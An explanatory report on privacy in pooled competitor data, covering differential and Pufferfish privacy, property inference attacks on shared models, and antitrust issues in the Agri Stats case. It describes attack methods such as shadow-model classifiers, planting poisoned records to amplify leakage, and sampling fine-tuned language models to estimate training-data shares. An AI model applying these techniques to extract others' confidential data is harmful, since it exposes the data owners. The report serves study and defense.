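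The Census Bureau planned to use per-record guarantees in County Business Patterns, its annual figures on establishments, jobs and payrolls. Its *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023) set the 2022 edition as the target. The Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on noise superseded that plan, and the Census Bureau is now evaluating alternatives, according to its *County Business Patterns Methodology*. The ban doesn't cover the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which belongs to the Department of Labor.

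Webb and colleagues object to per-record guarantees for two reasons. First, an agency would have to tell large businesses that they get strictly weaker protection than small ones, which is hard to defend as policy. Second, the guarantees hide whether an establishment is in the data, but the existence of a business like Disneyland is already public knowledge. A competitor wants a precise figure, so Webb and colleagues propose limiting precision instead.

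The system treats two possible headcounts x and y as close if |√x − √y| is at most 0.5, and its noise has to make close values hard to tell apart. For a shop with three employees, the close values run from 1.5 to 5. For Disneyland, they run from 35,810 to 36,190, a wider interval in absolute terms but a much narrower one as a percentage. A flat 10 percent rule would give 2.7 to 3.3 employees for the shop, which hides nothing, and about 32,600 to 39,800 for Disneyland, which is wider than necessary. The square root also matches what an attacker could learn without the published data. Someone who asked a random sample of local residents where they worked could estimate an employer's size with an error that grows with the square root of that size.

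Webb and colleagues tested this on the Bureau's confidential employment records for one state. The results were within 3 percent of the true figures for all but the smallest groups of establishments, which is much better than withholding most of the table.

The guarantee in that test was modest, however. An attacker who wants to know whether Disneyland has 36,000 or 36,190 employees, and who accepts a false alarm 5 percent of the time, could detect the higher number up to 74 percent of the time. If the higher number were 36,380, the limit would be above 99 percent. Disneyland publishes a similar figure, so it might not mind, but a meat processor that keeps its output secret would probably mind a great deal if a rival could learn it to within 1 percent. The guarantee also weakens as a company's number of establishments grows, and large processors have many plants.

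### Naming the secret directly

Another approach starts from the secret and works back to the noise. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala developed the best-known version, *Pufferfish privacy*, which they published in full in 2014. The publisher lists the facts to keep secret, pairs up the facts that readers must not be able to tell apart, and describes how the data might have arisen as a set of probability distributions. For every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, every distribution θ and every set T of possible outputs, the procedure M must satisfy

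P[M(X) ∈ T | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X) ∈ T | s₂, θ]

This formula resembles the definition of differential privacy, except that the dataset X is random, not just the noise. It limits how far an output can shift a reader's odds between s₁ and s₂, provided the reader's beliefs about the data are among the distributions on the publisher's list.

The secret can be very specific. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) gives the example of a company that publishes each department's average salary for 2023 but wants to hide whether more than a certain number of employees got a raise. The 2022 averages are already public, so the calculation has to take them into account.

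This approach can greatly reduce the noise needed for the five firms. Suppose the vendor wants to hide whether 40 or 60 percent of one firm's sales go to restaurants, and believes that restaurants pay $1 more than other buyers. The difference in sales mix changes the firm's average price by 20 cents and the pooled average by 4 cents. If the mix has no other effect on the average, noise of scale 0.04 is enough for ε = 1, which is a hundredth of the scale needed to hide the whole firm.

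But the smaller amount of noise is enough only if the vendor is right about restaurant prices. If restaurants really pay $5 more, the pooled average moves by 20 cents and the guarantee weakens to ε = 5, so a reader's odds could grow by a factor of 148 instead of 2.7. The noise also protects only the secret the vendor thought of. Four rivals who share their prices could still work out the fifth firm's average price to within 60 cents.

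*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2021) adapts Pufferfish to protect facts about a whole column of data. The secret may be a property of one dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a certain disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is nationally. It may also be a property of the population behind the data, such as the makeup of the population that a company targets, which could reveal its marketing strategy. In both cases, the paper assumes that records are independent draws from the same source, although columns within a record may be correlated. A firm's sales ledger would often violate this assumption, because sales under one contract share a price.

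Their practical method for dataset secrets adds normally distributed noise. The method is exact when the columns jointly follow a normal distribution and both the secret and the published figure are averages or similar quantities. It works approximately when the data come close to this. For secrets about an underlying rate, the publisher has to supply a model of which columns depend on which others.

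*Distribution privacy* needs fewer assumptions. Kawamoto and Murakami introduced it in 2019 for location data. The publisher names pairs of distributions that readers must not be able to tell apart, such as one in which 45 percent of people have high incomes and one in which 55 percent do. The publisher has to model how the published statistics behave in each case, but doesn't need a model of every column.

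*Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies the setting closest to a data pool. Several contributors' figures add up to a published total, and the secret can be the distribution that one contributor's data follows. The paper shows that the noise needed to hide this distribution depends only on that contributor's own statistics. Adding more firms to a pool therefore doesn't reduce the noise that the total needs, but it makes the total larger, so the same noise is smaller relative to it.

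### What the tests found

In *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, Chen and Ohrimenko (2023) were the first to test such methods, including the one from *Attribute Privacy*, on real data. They drew groups of 100 people from 1994 US census records and published each group's average age, years of education and weekly working hours, along with the number of women and the number of people who had never married. The secret was whether 45 or 55 percent of the group earned more than $50,000. Without noise, an attacker who had practiced on similar groups guessed correctly 75 percent of the time. With noise added at ε = 0.1, the attacker's success rate fell to nearly 50 percent, about the same as random guessing.

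The table gives the combined error in the five statistics, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

| Method | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise matched to the income secret | 177 | 35 | 7 |
| The same, using natural variation and adding noise only where income shows | 70 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Group privacy for all 100 people | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |

Both targeted methods are far more accurate than group privacy. But the attack failed at ε = 0.1, where the errors would be roughly 350 and 140, about twice those at ε = 0.2. The two counts can't exceed 100, and the averages are smaller still. With errors that large, the statistics were useless to everyone, which is largely why the attacker learned nothing about income.

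A bigger dataset wouldn't solve this. If high earners are older on average, raising their share from 45 to 55 percent shifts the average age by the same amount in a group of 100 as in a group of a million, so the noise has to cover the same shift. By contrast, protecting single records takes less noise as the dataset grows. Distribution privacy takes little noise only when the published statistics have little to do with the secret, or when the publisher needs to hide only small differences. For income gaps of up to 12 percentage points, the more accurate targeted method had a smaller error than ordinary differential privacy for single records.

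The results also come from favorable conditions, because Chen and Ohrimenko could estimate how the statistics behave from thousands of other records in the same census. They prove that modest mistakes in the model weaken the guarantee only modestly, but the publisher needs a way to know how large the mistakes are. A vendor with five contributors has no large sample of similar pools to learn from.

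### What happens after the second report

With differential privacy, a publisher can bound the total privacy loss from separate releases by adding up their ε values. This doesn't generally work with Pufferfish, and Bai and colleagues show how badly it can fail.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, the secret is whether a firm sells mainly to restaurants. A program prints two complete ledgers side by side. The left one always shows a firm that sells mainly to restaurants, and the right one always shows a firm that doesn't. One is the real ledger, and the program has drawn the other at random from all the plausible ones. A reader can't tell which is real and so learns nothing about the secret, which means that ε is 0. If the program runs again, however, the invented ledger will probably change and the real one won't, which reveals the firm's entire ledger to the reader.

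Naming more secrets doesn't prevent this. In another example, the data is a list of random bits and the publisher declares every bit secret. One run of the program reveals nothing about any single bit, but it takes only three runs on average to reveal them all. Allowing for a realistic range of beliefs about the data doesn't prevent it either.

Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological, and no vendor would design a report like this. Their general result matters more in practice. They prove that the ε values of Pufferfish procedures add up, and keep doing so after any further processing of the outputs, only if the procedures also satisfy conditions like those of differential privacy. The proof covers the version without δ, and they expect a similar result for the version with it.

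A publisher can therefore take an existing differentially private method and lower its ε until it also protects the named secret. How far ε must fall depends on how many records the secret affects and how strongly. A firm's sales mix affects a large part of its ledger, so much of the reduction in noise may disappear. Nuradha and Goldfeld offer a way to avoid this: a weaker definition that limits the average leak instead of the worst case, and whose guarantees do combine.

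Repetition also weakens methods that rely on natural variation to hide a secret. Random price fluctuations may hide a firm's sales mix in one weekly report, but over a year of reports most of them will cancel out and reveal the mix.

### When learning about the group is the point

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that most of these supposed leaks are facts that people share data to learn. Firms join a benchmarking pool to find out what their industry charges, and a hospital shares its records with a study so that doctors can learn about patients in general. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) study attacks that infer such facts from trained models and concede that the attacks are "difficult to distinguish from the intrinsic purpose of statistical machine learning".

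This reply is right for the smoking study but less convincing for five firms, because each firm makes up a fifth of the average, so the average is partly a fact about that firm. It also doesn't address a firm's worry about what competitors will do with accurate knowledge of the market, such as the forecast of chicken output based on breeder chicks.

The reply fails completely when the whole dataset belongs to one contributor. Suri and Evans describe a company that trains a spam filter on its own email. To recognize spam, the filter has to reflect what email is like in general, but its users don't need to know that 80 percent of this company's messages were negative in tone instead of the usual 50 percent. An outsider who inferred this shortly before the quarterly results could guess that the company was doing badly. Protecting each email with differential privacy wouldn't prevent the inference,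 because thousands of messages share the negative tone.

Suri and Evans distinguish intended learning from an attack by comparing the training data with a publicly known population. A model is meant to learn what email is like in general, but using it to learn how one company's email differs from the norm is an attack. By that standard, a firm that trains a model jointly with its competitors should worry more about revealing how its data differs from theirs than about exposing any single record.

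## Can one contributor learn another's secrets from a shared model?

In experiments, one contributor has been able to learn facts about another's data from a model they trained together, even though neither saw the other's records. Using only the finished model's predictions, attackers have worked out whether a partner's records described mostly men or mostly women, and whether its products were mostly books. Hiding the records during training doesn't prevent this, because the predictions still reflect what the model learned from them.

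### What hiding the records achieves

Suppose three companies want to know their average price without telling each other what they charge. Company A charges 104, B charges 98 and C charges 107. Each company splits its price into three random numbers that sum to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the other two companies.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
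| A's price | 61 | −20 | 63 | 104 |
| B's price | 15 | 50 | 33 | 98 |
| C's price | −40 | 72 | 75 | 107 |
| Total announced | 36 | 102 | 171 | 309 |

Each company then announces the total of the pieces it holds. These totals add up to 309, so the average price is 103, and no company has seen another's price. In real systems, the numbers wrap around at a large maximum, like hours on a clock, so that a single piece reveals nothing. This is secret sharing, one form of secure computation. Other forms calculate with encrypted numbers or use protected hardware. In principle, all of them can carry out the many calculations needed to train a model.

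None of these techniques stops a participant from subtracting its own figure from the result, so if only A and B took part, each would learn the other's price.

In *federated learning*, each company keeps its records on its own computers. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A server sends out a starting model, each participant calculates an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates into a new model and repeats the process.

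These updates can reveal the records behind them. For example, a simple model might predict an order's price by multiplying its weight and delivery distance by separate adjustable numbers, then adding the results and a third adjustable number. If the model trains on a single order and its prediction is off by *e*, the update changes the three numbers in proportion to *e* × weight, *e* × distance and *e*. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two changes by the third to get the order's exact weight and distance. An update based on many orders combines their effects, which makes individual orders harder to recover but still leaves some information about them. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks in which one participant used such intermediate results to infer statistical properties of the others'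 data, reconstruct their records or produce convincing imitations of them.

*Secure aggregation* hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. Participants still receive the combined model after every round, so a curious participant can compare many models instead of seeing only one. If there are only two participants, each can also subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's.

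In a *data clean room*, companies load their records into a shared environment where each can run only approved analyses and take away only the results. If the results are totals, the companies can combine and subtract them like any other published totals. If the result is a model, the clean room acts as the trusted intermediary that Zhang and colleagues assumed in their 2020 study of two-party training. That intermediary trains the model faithfully on both parties' data and gives them only access to it. The study's attack does not depend on how the records were hidden, so it applies equally to models from clean rooms, secure computation and federated learning.

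### The two-party experiment

The attacker in this experiment follows the rules and can only query the finished model. It also has a separate collection of similar records. It tries to determine whether an attribute such as gender splits 33:67 or 67:33 in its partner's data. The split in its own data is always 33:67.

In one test, each party supplied 2,000 records from a US census dataset, and the shared model used them to predict which of four education levels a person had. The attack took five steps:

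1. From 10,000 similar records, the attacker put together imitation partner datasets, half with one split and half with the other.
2. It added its own 2,000 records to each imitation and trained a *shadow model* on each combination, making 100 shadow models in all.
3. It gave every shadow model the same 1,000 records and noted the probability that the model assigned to each education level. This produced 4,000 numbers per model.
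4. It trained a classifier to tell from these numbers which split a shadow model had learned from.
5. It gave the same 1,000 records to the real shared model and ran the answers through the classifier.

A single prediction gives little information about the split between women and men in the training data. Several hundred extra women might shift each prediction only slightly, but the classifier can detect a pattern across thousands of predictions.

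Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on other kinds of data and models, with these results:

| Data and what the model predicts | Secret about the partner's data | Correct guesses with the attribute in the data | Correct guesses with it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records: education level | Gender | 83% | 81% |
| Census records: education level | Income | 98% | 96% |
| Patient records: hospital stay | Gender | 61% | 59% |
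| Patient records: hospital stay | Number of medical claims | 75% | 71% |
| Community statistics: crime rate | Divorce rate | 61% | 59% |
| Community statistics: crime rate | Income | 78% | 60% |
| Reviews of doctors: positive or negative | Doctors' specialty | not tested | 74% |
| Amazon products: good or bad reviews | Whether most are books | 86% | 72% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Each test used 100 partner datasets, and guessing would get at least 59 of them right about one time in 20, so the weakest results may be partly luck, though the strongest clearly aren't. Deleting the sensitive column, the obvious precaution, usually lowered the attacker's accuracy by only two to four percentage points.

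The honest party took this risk for a modest benefit. Its predictions were 0.58 to 5.90 percent more accurate than those of a model trained on its own data alone.

### Which secrets leak, and whose

To find out what causes the leak, Zhang and colleagues added an invented attribute to the census and patient records and controlled what it correlated with. When it correlated with what the model predicted, the attacker guessed the split correctly at least 74 percent of the time and often every time. When it correlated only with a few other columns, the attack mostly failed, with accuracy of 51 or 52 percent against neural networks and between 41 and 65 percent against logistic regression, a simpler kind of model.

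These failures offer limited reassurance, because real attributes tend to correlate with many columns. In the census records, gender also had no correlation with education level, but it correlated with five of the 11 other columns, and the attacker guessed the gender split correctly 81 percent of the time without the gender column. The paper explains that this can happen because income may depend on both skill and occupation, while education is related only to skill. If men and women have different occupations, a model that predicts education from income still learns a relationship that depends on the proportion of men and women in the data.

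In the chicken pool, the type of buyer probably affects the price, so a company's restaurant share would be among the secrets most likely to leak from a model that predicts prices.

A company that joins an existing pool is more exposed than the founding members, because they can compare the models from before and after it joined. In a test where a third party joined two others, the attacker worked out which value of the invented attribute was more common in the newcomer's data at least 99 percent of the time. For gender, with the gender column removed, the attacker succeeded between 63 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the splits.

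Adding contributors helps hide each one. Zhang and colleagues expect the signal to weaken with more than two parties, since the attacker can't easily tell whose data has the property. In a pool of eight equal companies, if one rival's restaurant share rises from 33 to 67 percent, the combined share of the attacker's seven rivals rises by only about five points. That change is much harder to detect than the one in the experiment, and an attacker who detected it still wouldn't know which rival had changed. But if six of the rivals shared their figures with the attacker, the seventh would be as exposed as the attacker's target in the two-party experiment.

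### Planting data to increase the leak

A dishonest contributor can make the model leak more. Suppose a partner supplies 900 orders, and the attacker wants to know whether more than 100 of them come from restaurants, which nearly always pay on time. The attacker contributes 100 fake restaurant orders, all marked as paid late. If the partner has only 50 restaurant orders, the fakes outnumber them and the model predicts that restaurants pay late. If the partner has 200, the model predicts that they pay on time. The attacker can tell the two cases apart by asking the model for one prediction.

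In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) built a more elaborate attack on the same principle. They tested it on census records and on a spam filter trained on Enron's emails, where the secret was how many messages were negative in tone. When planted records made up 9 to 10 percent of the training data, the attacker was right more than 90 percent of the time, although it saw only the model's final answers, not probabilities. It could distinguish some fairly similar shares, such as 5 and 10 percent.

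The attack even worked on an attribute that Chase and colleagues had assigned at random, so it was unrelated to the rest of the data. An earlier attack, which could inspect all of the model's parameters, did barely better than chance on this attribute, while the attack with planted data was nearly perfect. Being unrelated to the model's task therefore protects a secret only from contributors who supply honest data.

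One of eight equal contributors supplies 12.5 percent of the records, which is enough for this attack. But it would have to fake most of its records, which would make the model worse for the attacker too and might alert the vendor. Secure computation makes fake records harder to catch because nobody can inspect what is submitted.

### How precise the guesses are

Telling one-third from two-thirds is a crude test. Suri and Evans measured how much more an attacker can learn by comparing the attack to an opinion poll. Someone who polls *n* random records to estimate a share α has an average squared error of α(1 − α)/*n*. An attack that does equally well therefore leaks as much as a poll of

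n = α(1 − α) / (average squared error)

records. For example, if the true share is 50 percent and the attacker is typically off by five points, the model leaks as much as a poll of 0.25/0.0025 = 100 records.

Most of the models they tested leaked much less than that, even though the attacker could inspect their parameters. From models trained on census records or celebrity photographs, the attacker learned roughly as much as from a poll of 5 to 11 records, with a typical error of 15 to 22 percentage points when the true share is 50 percent. A model that estimated children's ages from hand X-rays leaked as much information as a poll of 269 records would provide, for an error of about three points. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so this model probably had to learn about sex differences to estimate age.

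The attacker also had trouble choosing between two possible shares unless they were far apart. To be right at least 75 percent of the time, it needed a difference of 20 points for the X-rays and 50 to 60 points for the census records and photographs. Zhang and colleagues had reached 81 percent for gender on census records with a difference of 34 points, but their model and task were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Test design also affects measured accuracy. Suri and Evans could reproduce the high accuracies of some earlier attacks only by copying the original test designs. Accuracy fell significantly when they took precautions, including keeping the attacker's records separate from the victim's and making all datasets the same size.

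An attacker may only want to know whether the training data includes a particular party or type of data. Abascal and colleagues studied systems in which the parties share only the first part of a model, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and keep their own final layers. The shared part tends to produce related lists for samples from the same source, especially if that source was in its training data. An attacker can therefore send it several samples from one source and check how closely the lists are related. This worked on celebrity photographs and on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, without shadow models. The attack worked much better with samples used in training, but it also succeeded with new samples from the same source. In a data pool, a similar test might show whether a competitor had started selling a new type of product.

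### Language models fine-tuned on private text

An attacker can learn much more precise facts from a model that generates text, because its output may resemble a random sample of its training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on doctor-patient conversations. They set the share of female patients in the dataset to 30, 50 or 70 percent, and the attacker had to estimate it.

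In the simplest attack, the attacker gave the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and let it write the rest. The attacker generated 2,000 texts for each of three openings, had GPT-4o label the patient in each text as male or female where possible, and calculated the share of women. In the second attack, the attacker counted how often words such as "his" and "ovaries" appeared in the output of shadow models and learned how these counts change with the share of women.

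The table shows the average error in percentage points for Llama 3, the newest of the three models. Some versions learned to produce whole conversations, including the patient's words, and others learned only the doctor's answers.

| True share of women | Sampling attack, whole conversations | Sampling attack, answers only | Word-count attack, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 23.6 | 8.3 |
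| 50% | 1.3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 14.0 | 10.7 |

For models trained on whole conversations, about 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below two percentage points. Sampling worked badly on models trained only on the answers, because the original model, which wrote about women 62.6 percent of the time, had more influence on the patients they invented. Asking a model directly for the percentage of women was also unreliable, with errors of up to 20 points.

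Information about illnesses leaked from both kinds of model, since doctors mention illnesses too. Mental and digestive disorders accounted for 5.1 and 12.7 percent of conversations, and the attacker's estimates for Llama 3 were off by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Childbirth accounted for 10.6 percent, and those estimates were off by 4.6 to 7.7 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the original model less likely to write about pregnancy and abortion.

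The researchers point out that a customer-service model could similarly reveal that a company serves mainly low-income customers. Their experiments involved a single data owner, but the method extends to a shared model. If two companies contributed equal amounts of data, either could estimate the share of low-income customers in the combined data, then subtract its own contribution to work out its partner's share. An error of 1.3 points in the combined estimate would become 2.6 points in the partner's. With eight equal contributors, the same subtraction would give only the average for the other seven.

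### Defenses

The most direct defense is to change the training data so that it no longer reflects the secret. An owner that wants to hide that 70 percent of its patients are women can discard some of the women's records until the split is even. A contributor could do this before sending data to a pool, without trusting anyone else, but it wastes data and has to happen before training.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, tried to hide the secret by training the finished model further, so that half of the fictional patients it generates are women, whatever the true share. They used two standard methods: DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and GRPO, which scores groups of texts. The table gives the attacker's average error in percentage points for models that had learned whole conversations.

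| Defense | Sampling attack | Word-count attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Evenly split training data | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Further training with DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| Further training with GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| *Always guessing 50 percent* | *13.0* | *13.0* |

The further training barely changed the quality of the model's medical answers, and it defeated the sampling attack. But the word-count attack still did better than guessing, because the defense changes how many women the model writes about without removing every difference in vocabulary. The sampling attack also regained some accuracy when it used openings that the defense hadn't trained on, with an error of 11.7 points against DPO and 7.6 against GRPO.

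An earlier defense, *property unlearning*, failed in a similar way. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (*Lessons Learned*, 2022) adjusted a finished model until a particular attacker could no longer infer a property of its training data. This worked well against that attacker but not against others trained for the same purpose, which relied on different parts of the model. The researchers suspect that no adjustment after training can remove such a property completely without making the model much less useful.

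Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, borrows a rule from research on fairness. *Equalized odds* requires a model to make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates for two groups, such as men and women. The paper proves that

attacker's advantage ≤ Δ × W

where Δ is the largest difference between the groups in how often the model says yes to people with the same true outcome. W, which is at most 1, measures how much the group's share differs between the two datasets the attacker is trying to tell apart. If the choice is between 33 and 67 percent women for every outcome, W is 0.34. With Δ reduced to 0.1, the advantage is then at most 0.034, which means the attacker is right no more than 51.7 percent of the time.

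Naidu trained a model on one group, then fine-tuned it mainly on the other with a penalty for breaking the fairness rule. The attacker compared the model's accuracy on the two groups, since a model is usually more accurate on the group it learned from. Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 14.3 to 2.5 points on census income data, and the gap between groups in a credit dataset from 14.0 to 6.0 points. In data on criminal defendants, the gap grew from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

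This attacker is much weaker than the one in the two-party experiment. The proof treats the attacker's advantage as the difference in how often the model outputs "yes" for each population, so it doesn't cover an attacker who feeds 1,000 detailed answers to a classifier. Naidu expects the defense to weaken such attacks too but didn't test this.

All these methods require the owner to name the secret in advance. In a pool, each company would have to tell whoever trains the model what it wants to hide, unless it altered its own data first.

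### Would this work on a competitor?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk. It reveals a general fact about a dataset, for example that most of its photographs show white men, but hardly anything about a particular person in it. At worst, the fact might embarrass the model's producer.

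This is mostly right about individuals, although such facts can help with other attacks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, trained an attacker to guess a hidden attribute of individual images. Its accuracy rose from 50 to 89.4 percent when it first inferred how common the attribute was in the model's training data and balanced its own training data accordingly. But the images were small pictures of animals and vehicles from a standard dataset, and the attacker had access to the model's internals, so the result is weak evidence of danger to people.

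The argument does not reassure a company about its competitors, because the general fact is what competitors want to learn. Domingo-Ferrer also makes an exception that fits companies well. If a smartphone in federated learning holds only its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is a property of the owner. A sales ledger is likewise entirely about one company, so a property of the ledger is a property of that company.

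Companies get little protection from the attacks' need for similar data and a specific guess. A competitor's own ledger covers the same market, and its staff can easily think of something worth testing, such as whether a rival has moved into restaurant sales. The sampling attack on language models doesn't need similar data. The need for a guess does protect some secrets. The shadow-model attack can only choose among answers the attacker has listed, so it couldn't produce the names of a rival's customers, for example.

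A more serious objection is that the attacks are too coarse. A chicken company probably already knows whether a rival sells mainly to restaurants, and would learn more from a five-point shift in that share. When Zhang and colleagues had an attacker choose among five possible gender splits, from 10:90 to 90:10, it was right only 44 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Attacks on language models can be accurate to within one or two points, but a benchmarking pool is mostly tables, where errors of 15 points or more seem to be common.

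Real competitors also differ in more ways than the parties in these experiments. The researchers usually drew both parties' records from the same source and changed only the secret attribute, so any other differences between the datasets were small and random. Two chicken companies may differ in region, plant size, contracts and prices. An attacker that trains shadow models on its own ledger could mistake a rival's lower prices for a larger share of restaurant sales. These experiments didn't use real competitors' records, so they can't show how often an attacker would make that mistake.

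## Does a firm need to identify its rivals to gain from pooled data?

A firm can gain a lot from pooled data without identifying any of its rivals. If a chicken company learns that six of its seven competitors charge more than it does for the same tray of drumsticks, it can raise its price with little fear of losing customers, whoever the six are. A seller deciding what to charge next week may only need to know where it stands in the market and how soon the others would react, not a particular company's price or sales mix, which is what attacks on records and models try to recover.

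### How seeing the market weakens competition

*Market observability* is how well firms can see their competitors' choices of price, output and terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the proposed Agri Stats settlement to the court and the public, describes three ways market observability can weaken competition.

Firms may stop cutting prices because they expect rivals to match every cut. Suppose a processor sells 1,000 cases a week at a profit of $10 each. If it lowers its price by $2 and sells 500 more cases, its weekly profit rises from $10,000 to $12,000. Once its rivals match the cut, it sells 1,000 cases again at a profit of $8 each, or $8,000 a week. The cut is worth making if rivals take a year to notice. If they notice within a week, the processor earns an extra $2,000 once and then $2,000 less than it originally did every week.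 The firms don't need an agreement for this to happen, and the rivals don't need to know who cut first, only that the going rate has dropped.

Observability also helps a cartel catch members who cheat. Say five firms have agreed on a high price and each earns $20,000 a month. A firm that undercuts the others earns $80,000 a month until they notice, after which a two-year price war leaves every firm with $5,000 a month. Compared with keeping to the agreement, the cheating firm gains $60,000 for each month it goes undetected, then loses $15,000 a month for 24 months, or $360,000. Cheating therefore pays only if it goes undetected for more than six months, which is hard when every firm gets a monthly report.

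A cartel is also easier to start when firms expect to catch cheats quickly, because they have more reason to trust the agreement.

Buyers are at a further disadvantage if they can't see the data. A supermarket that knew it was paying more than other chains would demand a lower price, but only the processor has that information. According to the complaint in the Federal Register, an Agri Stats employee told a restaurant group that giving it the reports "would not be prudent", because the group might quote the profit figures in its next negotiation with Tyson. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information* quotes Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the antitrust division, who calls it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors that they consider too sensitive for the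 wider market.

### When shared averages help buyers

Whether better information in a seller's hands harms buyers depends partly on what the seller uses it to decide. Suppose a single seller has no production costs. At a price of p, its customers buy 140 − p units when demand is strong and 60 − p when it is weak, and the two are equally likely. The seller can either set a price and sell as much as customers want, or produce a fixed amount and accept whatever price it fetches. The buyers' gain in the table is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

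| What the seller sets | What it knows about demand | Seller's average profit | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Only the average | 2,500 | 2,050 |
| Price | Whether it is strong or weak | 2,900 | 1,450 |
| Output | Only the average | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Output | Whether it is strong or weak | 2,900 | 1,450 |

The seller gains from the information whether it sets prices or output. Buyers lose if it sets prices, because it charges most when they want the product most, but they gain if it sets output, because it produces more when they want more. The economist Xavier Vives found a similar reversal in 1984 in a model of two competing firms. Information about demand increased the total benefit to firms and buyers when the firms chose output and reduced it when they chose prices.

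Chicken processors decide months ahead how many birds to raise and negotiate prices much more often, so this theory alone doesn't settle whether their pool helps or harms buyers. The theory also assumes that the firms aren't colluding.

In models like these, an average can be as useful as the separate figures. If several firms have independent and equally accurate estimates of demand, the average contains all the information about demand that the separate estimates do. Firms that only want to plan production therefore have little need for each other's individual figures, so a pool that shares those figures deserves more suspicion. But replacing them with an average won't protect buyers if the average itself helps the firms raise prices.

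### When less detail helps a cartel

A cartel is harder to police when its members see only the average price. If one of five equal firms cuts its price by $10, the average falls by $2, and the others can't tell which firm is responsible. They can still punish the cheat by cutting their prices too. But weak demand could also have lowered the average, so they would sometimes start a price war by mistake. This is the usual argument that aggregation protects competition.

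In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed that detailed information can make collusion harder, because it also helps a firm that wants to cheat. Suppose each member of a cartel has promised to stay out of the others' home regions. A rival charges either $90 or $110 in its region, with equal probability, and the product costs $80 to make. A firm that can see a price of $110 can undercut it at $109 and earn $29 on each unit. A firm that knows only the two possible prices could also try $109, but it would make a sale only half the time and earn $14.50 on average. Charging $89 would always win the sale but earn just $9. If cheating would set off a price war that costs the firm the equivalent of $20 a unit, the firm cheats only when it can see the $110 price.

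Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a real cartel of graphite producers whose members passed around a calculator, each secretly adding its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. This crude form of secure computation helped the cartel. They also identify conditions under which full transparency is best for a cartel, so neither detailed nor aggregated data is safe in every market.

### What the meat processors sent and got back

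According to the complaint, when a processor joined Agri Stats, a specialist spent two to three weeks connecting its ledgers to Agri Stats' systems. The processor then sent its sales ledger, wage rates, feed costs, bird weights, death rates and production line speeds. It had to submit data from all its facilities to receive any reports. Agri Stats audited the figures, so processors could trust them more than a competitor's own word. The participants accounted for at least 90 percent of the chicken market, 80 percent of pork and about 90 percent of turkey.

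For each product, the sales report showed a processor how its price compared with the market and how much more it would earn by raising its price. This example uses invented figures for a processor that sells 200,000 pounds of an item a week.

| Line in the report | Figure |
|---|---|
| The processor's own price | $1.10 a pound |
| National average | $1.16 a pound |
| Average of the top quarter | $1.24 a pound |
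| Rank by price | 7th of 8 |
| Extra revenue at the national average | $12,000 a week |
| Extra revenue at the top-quarter average | $28,000 a week |

None of these lines gives a particular rival's price. But a processor whose price ranks seventh of eight knows only one other seller is cheaper, so a customer who refuses a price increase has few cheaper alternatives. The extra revenue is the price gap multiplied by the quantity sold, which assumes the processor would lose no customers. According to the complaint, the reports gave no similar estimate of what a processor could earn by charging less and selling more.

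### How averages can push prices up

Prices can rise without any processor knowing who charges what, if those below the published average raise their prices to match it and those above it don't lower theirs. Suppose eight processors charge 100, 102, 104 and so on up to 114 cents, for an average of 107. If the four below the average raise their prices to 107 and the other four change nothing, the next reported average is 109. Five processors are now below it, and if they all raise their prices to 109, the average rises to just over 110. This can continue until everyone charges nearly 114 cents. If the processors above the average also moved toward it, the average would stay about the same.

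The government alleges that Tyson did something like this. In January 2010, Tyson's prices for packaged fresh chicken were 3.8 cents a pound below the national average, and it began using the weekly reports to raise them and close that gap. Competitors were raising their prices too, and a Tyson executive complained that the company also had to "out run" their increases. By May 2012, Tyson's average price for these products had risen by more than 20 percent.

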